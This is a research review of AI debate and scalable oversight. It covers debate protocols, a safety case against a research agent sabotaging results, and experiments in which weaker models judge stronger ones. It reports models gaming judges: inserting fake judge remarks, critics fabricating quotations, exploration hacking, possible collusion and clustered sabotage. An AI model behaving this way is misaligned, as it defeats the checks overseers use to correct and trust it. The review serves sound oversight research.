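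Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave a first reply in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the honest debater in this protocol needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. This requires the honest debater to be able to work through the whole argument, down to every question that a person might have to settle. That is feasible for the ledger. But suppose a claim splits into 99 parts, each part into 99 more, and each of those into 99 again. The judge may need to answer only one question, but the debaters have to work through about 970,000. With two more levels, the number is about 9.5 billion. The original form of debate could skip nearly all of these questions by following a single branch.

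Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried to keep that shortcut in their 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*. The defender, now called the prover, again splits the claim into parts. The critic, now called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the bad part. The prover then has to show that one of the estimates is wrong.

For the 1,000-step argument, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't correct any of these estimates, because it can't identify the bad step either. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. But an honest prover with 1,000 sound steps would get the same estimates. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities don't change the conclusion.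 In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain that the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable, which is safe but not useful.

Li and colleagues note two more limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol may fail on a particular one. The estimator has a winning strategy against any given dishonest prover, but that strategy can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways, which makes the estimator harder to train.

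Their own protocol removes both limits. In their main example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of hitting an error, without knowing where the errors are. If the defender had said that only 50 papers qualify, one wrongly counted paper would be enough to overturn the claim, and a random pick might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The rules let the critic object that such a claim is too sensitive to a single error, and the defender then loses at once.

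The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is roughly one divided by the critic's chance of hitting an error with the best way of picking at random. For 66 papers out of 99 it is about 4. If the debate goes d levels deep, the critic catches a false claim with a probability of at least

1 / ρᵈ.

With three levels this is 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Reading everything would mean checking 970,000 endpoints. But when a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000 and random picking is no better than reading every step. The same is true of the ledger, where both halves must be right, so ρ is 2 at each split and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, across all ten. A critic who couldn't add would have no advantage there over a judge who read every row.

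Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks for human verdicts and uses no knowledge of how people reach them. The number of verdicts any such protocol needs grows like ρᵈ. Doing better would require some knowledge of how human judgement works internally, and they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code". So their protocol disqualifies an obfuscated argument of 1,000 necessary steps without finding its hidden flaw.

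They consider this a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that fails if one fuzzy judgement changes. But safety claims often have this form. The conclusion that the drug does not damage the liver might require each of 200 suspicious cases to have some other cause. One exception would overturn it, so ρ is 200, and a low limit on ρ would rule out the argument even if every case did have another cause. The defender would then need a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, and there may not be one.

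### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* sets out the argument and evidence that a system will be safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and then sends out something like a research paper. A version of the model trained to check papers through debate reviews it repeatedly, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company then resets the datacentre.

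The argument has four main claims, and Buhl and colleagues say plainly that it is not strong with current techniques.

| Claim | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at the debate game | A way to show that it isn't avoiding arguments that would score well |
| An agent that is good at the game gives wrong answers only rarely | Evidence that the relevant questions are stable and that human judges have few systematic errors |
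| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | A demonstration that training continues often enough |
| An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis showing that sabotage takes many bad actions, even if it is slow and subtle |

In the first claim, being good at the game means being close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. Training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a critic never used a strong counterargument, it would never earn a reward for it, and the debates could settle into a pattern that only looks like an equilibrium. Researchers call it *exploration hacking* when a model holds back in this way to avoid having its behaviour changed. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for ruling this out, such as studying the model's internal workings, but count the lack of a working method as a major gap. Researchers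 also don't know whether ordinary training would find the equilibrium in a realistic time.

The second claim involves a hypothetical process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each branch. This process would be far too large to run. For the claim to hold, debate must give the same answers as the process, and those answers must be true. The proofs for stable arguments support the first requirement, but nobody has shown that most questions in AI research are stable.

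The second half could fail even with a perfect judge. Some true claims may have no step-by-step argument, for instance when a researcher has learned from experience which projects tend to work. There may also be convincing arguments for false claims. For example, a defender could use "liver damage" to mean raised enzymes in one branch and liver failure in another, so that each part is true in its own sense but the whole is false. Cross-examination would expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate would not.

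The third claim relies on continuing to train the agent while it works, so that bad habits don't have time to grow. This is the easiest claim to support, but only where single mistakes do little damage, because the training corrects mistakes after they happen.

The last claim depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is bad, a run has 200 actions, and successful sabotage takes five bad ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of five or more in one run is about two in a million. But the same error rate allows 200 bad actions over 1,000 runs, and an agent that chose when to misbehave could put all of them into one run. So the company would have to show that bad actions don't cluster, as well as that they are rare on average. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating between runs, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledge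 that copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages.

### Judges who make systematic errors

Asking more judges averages out random errors but not systematic ones, and debate can make the systematic ones matter more because the debaters influence which question the judge gets. Suppose a dispute could end in any of 1,000 questions and the judge is wrong about ten of them. The judge is 99% accurate on a question drawn at random. But a defender that has learned which ten the judge gets wrong can build an argument whose only false claim answers one of them. The critic correctly takes the debate to that claim, but the judge accepts it. Training then rewards the defender for lying, which makes it more likely to use the same trick again.

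Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this *judge hacking*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they consider it crucial that a judge withstand the worst claims debaters can reach, not just average ones. The proofs show that an honest critic can bring the debate to a false claim with some known probability, but they assume that the judge will then recognise it as false. If the judge does not, the guarantees fail. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the same point about people, who may see the flaw and fail to treat it as one. Irving and Askell (2019) suggested that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability, and measured results with real judges are mixed.

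*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) offers a partial fix. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The critic may write a rule that picks out up to that fraction of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that holds up under any errors the critic chooses, and therefore under the judge's real errors too.

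It is hard to say which questions the fraction refers to. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions that people normally face, but trained debaters could produce very strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. In the comments, Wei Dai worried that the rule could instead give the critic too much power. Questions about one drug and one organ are a tiny share of all questions, so the critic could overrule the judge on every one of them, and even an honest defender would lose. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing".

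Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest using juries of judges who differ from each other. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are unrelated, two or more will be wrong on the same question only 2.8% of the time. This leaves fewer errors to exploit, but debaters trained against the jury would look for the ones that remain. If the judges share a blind spot, as copies of one model probably would, adding more of them does not remove it.

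Another approach is a guarantee that allows for the judge's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives one for a person questioning a single model. Whoever applies it has to supply a limit on how often a check passes a false claim and a limit on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Nobody knows either number for the drug review.

A debate can mislead the judge even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can produce the right verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys. For example, two models might correctly establish that a drug does not damage the liver, but the debate might be so reassuring that an official approves the drug without asking about the kidneys.

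## Experiments where a weaker model judges a stronger one

The guarantees for debate assume a judge who recognises a false claim when the debaters reach one. To test how real judges do, researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge, since it is cheaper than a person. A stronger model argues about questions with known answers, and the researchers count how often the weaker model reaches the right verdict. They compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for its answer, and with the judge's unaided answers. The debaters in these experiments follow written instructions and are not trained to win.

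### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the answers but not the story. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds and could quote the story through a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified. With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, the model judge was right 76% of the time after debate, compared with 48% without help, 54% after consultancy and 92.5% when it could read the story itself. Human judges were more accurate than the model, and debate also helped them most. They were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate.

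Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without training them. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most convincing one. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, whereas more persuasive consultants, who argued without an opponent, led to less accurate ones.

But hiding the story from the judge makes debate look better than it would on most work. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess, so almost any genuine quotation helps. If the question is where the captain hid the map, one verified sentence may settle it, and the debaters have done little more than a search engine would. The quotation tool also stops a dishonest debater from making up a different story, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see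 the passage. The official with the drug review can already open every paper and needs help weighing them.

Consultancy is also easy to beat in this design, because the researchers had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a debate always includes someone arguing for the right one. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

The judge in these experiments reads the whole exchange instead of checking one small claim as in the ledger example. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, study the limits of debate without a fixed structure.

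### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model, which is closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for.

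Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone. On text tasks with no hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from reading debates and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debates than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. On tasks that normally hid an article from the judge, judges did best when they were allowed to read it. Extra rounds of debate made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to these models because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

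They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A consultant then convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices and somewhat more of the right ones.

Two judges with the same overall accuracy can reward different numbers of wrong answers. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the stronger model chose the right answer 84% of the time. Over 100 such questions, a judge that accepts every answer gives 84 correct verdicts and rewards 16 wrong answers. A judge that rejects ten of the right answers and ten of the wrong ones also gives 84 correct verdicts but rewards six wrong answers, so training with it would reinforce fewer mistakes.

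### Whether a protocol favours the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They ask how much more a model would earn by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. Let a be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it. Let b be the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that one instead. The *agent score difference* is

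log a − log b.

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so arguing honestly gets a higher reward. A judge that believes everything has a = b = 1 and a difference of 0, but it could still have high accuracy if the model it judges usually argues for the correct answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose its side on school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

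Their own trial used a variant that simplifies to 2(a − b). Debate scored about 1.4, the judge alone 1.24 and consultancy at most 0.37. The judge therefore gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.85 with debate, compared with 0.81 when it decided alone. That gain is small, and the trial had only 100 school mathematics problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. Consultancy did much worse than debate, but a single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23, so the chance to ask questions seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

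The models in the trial argued for false answers only because the researchers told them to, so the result depends on how closely an instructed lie resembles one a model would tell for its own reasons. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at a protocol's worst cases, because a good average can include a rare but very harmful mistake.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate. It did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did as well or better when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments. Elasky and Nakasako then worked with Goyal on a different design, in which debate did better.

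In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model, the proposer, answers a problem and defends its answer. A critic, a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it judges false. This also makes consultancy a fairer comparison, because the consultant is no longer assigned the wrong answer half of the time. The tasks are 976 programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge sees the whole problem and answer.

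The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for one kind of answer, such as wrong answers, is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A hit is a wrong answer that the judge marks as wrong, a false alarm is a right answer that it marks as wrong, and a miss is a wrong answer that it marks as right. The F1 score for wrong answers is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), and macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for right answers. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves everything is 75% accurate, but its F1 score is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that approves 65 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.73. Macro-F1 is therefore much lower for a judge that never objects, which is the typical failing of a judge in consultancy.

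Debate raised macro-F1 on three of the five pairings of debater and judge.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
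| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The original prompt had made the consultancy judge worse by telling it to distrust the proposer's defence. On the three pairings where debate helped, the improvement was of the kind more useful for training. The judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before.

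Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judge's macro-F1 hardly changed, and on the three successful pairings 94 to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. An answer, one independent critique and a verdict would therefore have worked about as well with fewer steps. Replacing the critic with a second consultant that defended its own answer did not work as well on the two code pairings where the researchers tried it. Rebuttals may still matter during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.

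The researchers found that pairings succeeded only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The judge also had to test the critic's claims. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped doing this and instead summarised what the two sides had said. Carro and colleagues likewise found that debate helped people, but not weaker models, correct their judgements.

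A further test supports the first condition. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B and kept the same debates. The better judge had less to learn from the critic, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score after debate stayed at about 0.84.

Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show whether one matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable. The two null results rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not a smaller one.

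Readers also objected that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate, because it favours judges that approve and reject about equally often. If half of the answers are right, a judge that approves 50% at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that approves 90% at random has about 0.40, though neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures. Debate still gained 8 to 11 points on the three successful pairings and about 1 point on the others, so the choice of measure does not explain the difference between the pairings. Another reader pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same developer, so the critic might miss the same errors as the judge, or the two might understand each other unusually well.

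The conditions suggest a check that a developer could run before relying on debate, but it requires problems with known answers. Code and puzzles also make a critic's claims easy to test. If a critic says a program fails on a particular input, the judge can trace what the program does with that input. The official has no comparable way to test a critic's claim that the patients missing from the registry would have changed the conclusion of the drug review.

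### Larger gaps in ability

The judges in these pairings were only somewhat weaker than the debaters, but scalable oversight may have to work across much larger gaps. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight changes with the gap. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, calculated here from people's votes between chatbot answers. A lead of 400 points means people are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The researchers had models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability.

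"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that, with a gap of 400 Elo points between the overseer and the stronger model, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate. The estimates for the other three games, which involve finding a hidden traitor, spotting sabotaged code and preventing a simulated escape, are between 9% and 14%. The estimate for debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins. These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then oversees the next.

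The slopes of the lines are more encouraging. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because a stronger model strengthens both opposing debaters. That reasoning fails if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues note advanced models might do.

### Debaters who have not trained to win

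The proofs about debate assume near-optimal debaters, but the debaters in these experiments were models trained to be helpful and honest assistants, then instructed to argue a case. Kenton and colleagues point out that this training may make them poor liars, which would make it easier for the judge to find the truth.

Picking the most persuasive of several arguments is a partial substitute for training. Khan and colleagues found that it made verdicts more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues, who picked the best of four, found no clear improvement. This method can only find arguments that the model already makes fairly often. Suppose one argument in 100,000 exploits a blind spot of the judge. A debater that picks the best of 16 would find one about once in 6,000 tries, while a training run with a million arguments would produce about ten and reinforce each of them.

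A commenter on the forum post for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposed training a consultant to be convincing and slightly bad, to test whether the pressure really favours honesty. The commenter also thought that picking the best of several arguments is too pessimistic in one respect, because it gives the consultant something like a perfect model of the judge.

The critic in the proposer-critic experiments was even further from a trained debater, because it was free to agree with the proposer. One reader objected that this setup is closer to a grader with an assistant than to a debate, and the researchers accepted that it is not adversarial. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was only about as reliable as the critic. A critic trained to win might be less reliable.

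## Experiments that train a model against an imperfect judge

In the experiments so far, the judge's verdicts had no effect on the models that argued. When the verdicts are used to train a model, they change which answers the judge sees. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 540 + 80 = 620 answers, for an average reward of 0.62 if each accepted answer earns 1 and each rejected answer earns 0. If the judge often accepts one kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common. Suppose the model later gets only 500 problems right, but the judge now accepts 90% of its wrong answers too. The average reward has risen to 0.90, while accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50%.

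This pattern, in which reward rises while true quality falls, is the signature of reward hacking. The judge has not changed, but its verdicts no longer indicate whether an answer is correct. The correlation between acceptance and correctness (each coded as 1 or 0) has dropped from 0.71 to 0. The reward curve alone would not reveal this, because reward also rises when a model really improves. Researchers therefore run these experiments on problems with known answers and keep the answers out of training.

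### What makes a judge easy to fool

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in 2022 with learned reward models. Optimising the reward model's score improved results at first and then made them worse, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The size of the model being trained seemed to matter little. A model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers noted that other internal findings contradicted this.

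Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a newer version with language models as judges. Two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. A frozen judge received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows results for five of the twelve pairings, from the start of training to step 150, on problems not used in training.

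| Judge | Model in training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Unlike in the earlier work, no pairing clearly improved at first, and none gained more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be noise, so the short training run may have limited it.

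The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted it. (Models that train on human approval can learn to mislead people too.)

It matters for scalable oversight whether hacking depends on the gap between judge and model or on the judge alone. Engels and colleagues estimated the success of oversight from the gap. If that is right, a judge of fixed quality gets less useful as the models it oversees improve. Wang compared pairings in which the two explanations make different predictions, using the share of wrong answers that a judge newly accepts, out of those it rejected at the start:

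h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ and f are the rates at which it accepts wrong answers before and during training. For the 7B judge and the smaller model, f rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so h was about 0.37.

The 3B judge had a larger size advantage over the model it was judging than the 7B judge did, but it was fooled sooner. It was 6.3 times the size of the 0.5B model, and its h reached one half after about 26 steps. The 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of the 1.5B model, and its h took about 90 steps to reach the same level. Over all twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size was a poor guide when comparing judges from different developers. With the 0.5B model, h levelled off at 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge.

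As Wang notes, twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the models they judge. A good score before training also doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist hacking. Wang cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that more accurate checkers for mathematics still got hacked, especially after fine-tuning.

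### Training with a critic

Debate should make hacking harder because a second model is rewarded for pointing out the first model's attempts to mislead the judge. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement, but its experiment used multiple-choice questions about stories and assigned debaters the wrong answer half of the time, so it could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

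*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind experiment from August 2026, tested this directly. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. The model in training, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, worked on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

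In the single-player baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes that favour the solution, and the critic's is the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both also write reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent can read. The correct answers served only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

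The baseline model quickly learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks into its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked early and then declined.

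Under debate, the correlation between verdicts and correct answers held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Reward from | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, single player | 72.6% |
| Judge, debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers that a method closes. Here it is

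(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less precise than it looks because the researchers had only one run with correct answers, though they pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs. If the true peak of that one run were 75.9%, the lower end of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap. A gain of 2 points is also small.

The researchers could see that the baseline had peaked at 72.6% only because they had the answers. A developer training a model to write drug reviews would see the reward keep rising and have no obvious reason to stop, so a method that stays near its best level is worth much more than one that briefly reaches a similar level and then gets worse.

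Part of the stability could come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Both changes would delay hacking as well as progress. But the debate model reached a higher peak, so slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge accurate, or why the debate model's accuracy levels off below the level reached by training on correct answers.

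Hacking developed faster when the model was trained on a fifth of the data. The researchers suggest that a judge's blind spots are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the problem. A model can therefore learn a trick on a few problems and use it on others. This would also explain why scores from the judge carried over to new problems better than scores from the answer checker did.

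Two simpler remedies both did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose between two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the model had to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

The rewards also overrode the instructions. The researchers told the critic to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to look for the strongest evidence against the solution. In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes mentioning the instruction in its solution. Training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before.

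### When the critic fools the judge

A critic with a reward of 1 − r gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic learned to exploit this. It condemned every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

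The solver nevertheless became more accurate. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects nearly everything, but correct solutions still receive twice as much reward on average. Such a judge can still improve the solver, but it would be much less useful for checking finished work. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the company uses a research paper only if it passes every review, and such a judge would block nearly all papers.

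*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different results partly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems, and their judge could already assess most of the solutions. The Google DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Google DeepMind's experiments used harder problems and more capable models, so the solver and critic both had more to learn besides rhetoric.

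The other difference is a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the Google DeepMind critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for any excess. All three limits worked about equally well. The critic settled on pointing out steps the solver really had skipped and quibbling about the wording of problems, which rarely won a majority of the votes. Speaking last cannot explain the contrast, since the critic also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind experiment.

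The two experiments therefore disagree less than they seem to. The Google DeepMind researchers think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint. In 150 words, a critic could tell the official that the drug review left out a trial, but would struggle to explain to someone new to the subject how patchy follow-up biases a patient registry.

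A limit also cannot make up for a very weak judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and kept its verdicts under fifty words, the critic began to make up quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these falsehoods. Letting the solver reply refocused the judge on the mathematics, though the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

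It is unclear how much training the critic contributes. In preliminary Google DeepMind runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Gould and colleagues (2026) picked the best of many arguments as a substitute for training, and found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. The Google DeepMind researchers also trained critics on the correct answers. Critics easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved slowly when the goal was to convince the judge of what they had found. The judge may change its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for a critic to learn from, which would limit how much any critic can help.

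### Rubrics for tasks without answer keys

All of these experiments used an answer key to reveal the hacking. Fuzzy tasks have no answer key, and developers often use a rubric instead. A rubric breaks a vague goal into criteria, which helps only if the judge applies each criterion correctly.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI judges with human ratings on about 5,000 judgements. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On yes-or-no checklists for chemistry answers and health advice, they gave the same verdict as people 70 to 80% of the time. Graded scales were harder. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with people. For essays by language learners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges averaged 0.38 with each other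 and 0.18 with the human ratings. Human raters reached 0.50 among themselves. (On some other sets the human raters agreed with each other no better than the AI judges agreed with them, so part of the problem is that people disagree about quality.)

For long answers to everyday questions, no AI judge did significantly better than a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. This doesn't prove that the judges were responding to style, but a model trained against such a judge could probably get much of the available reward by sounding like ChatGPT.

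Adding more judges would help less than it would if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a cheaper kind of model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. In the cases where Jev made its most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive language models repeated the same errors. A developer who checked for hacking with a second AI judge could therefore easily get the same wrong answer twice. In Wang's experiment, wrong solutions that had fooled the larger Qwen judges also partly fooled a Llama judge, but those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly did.

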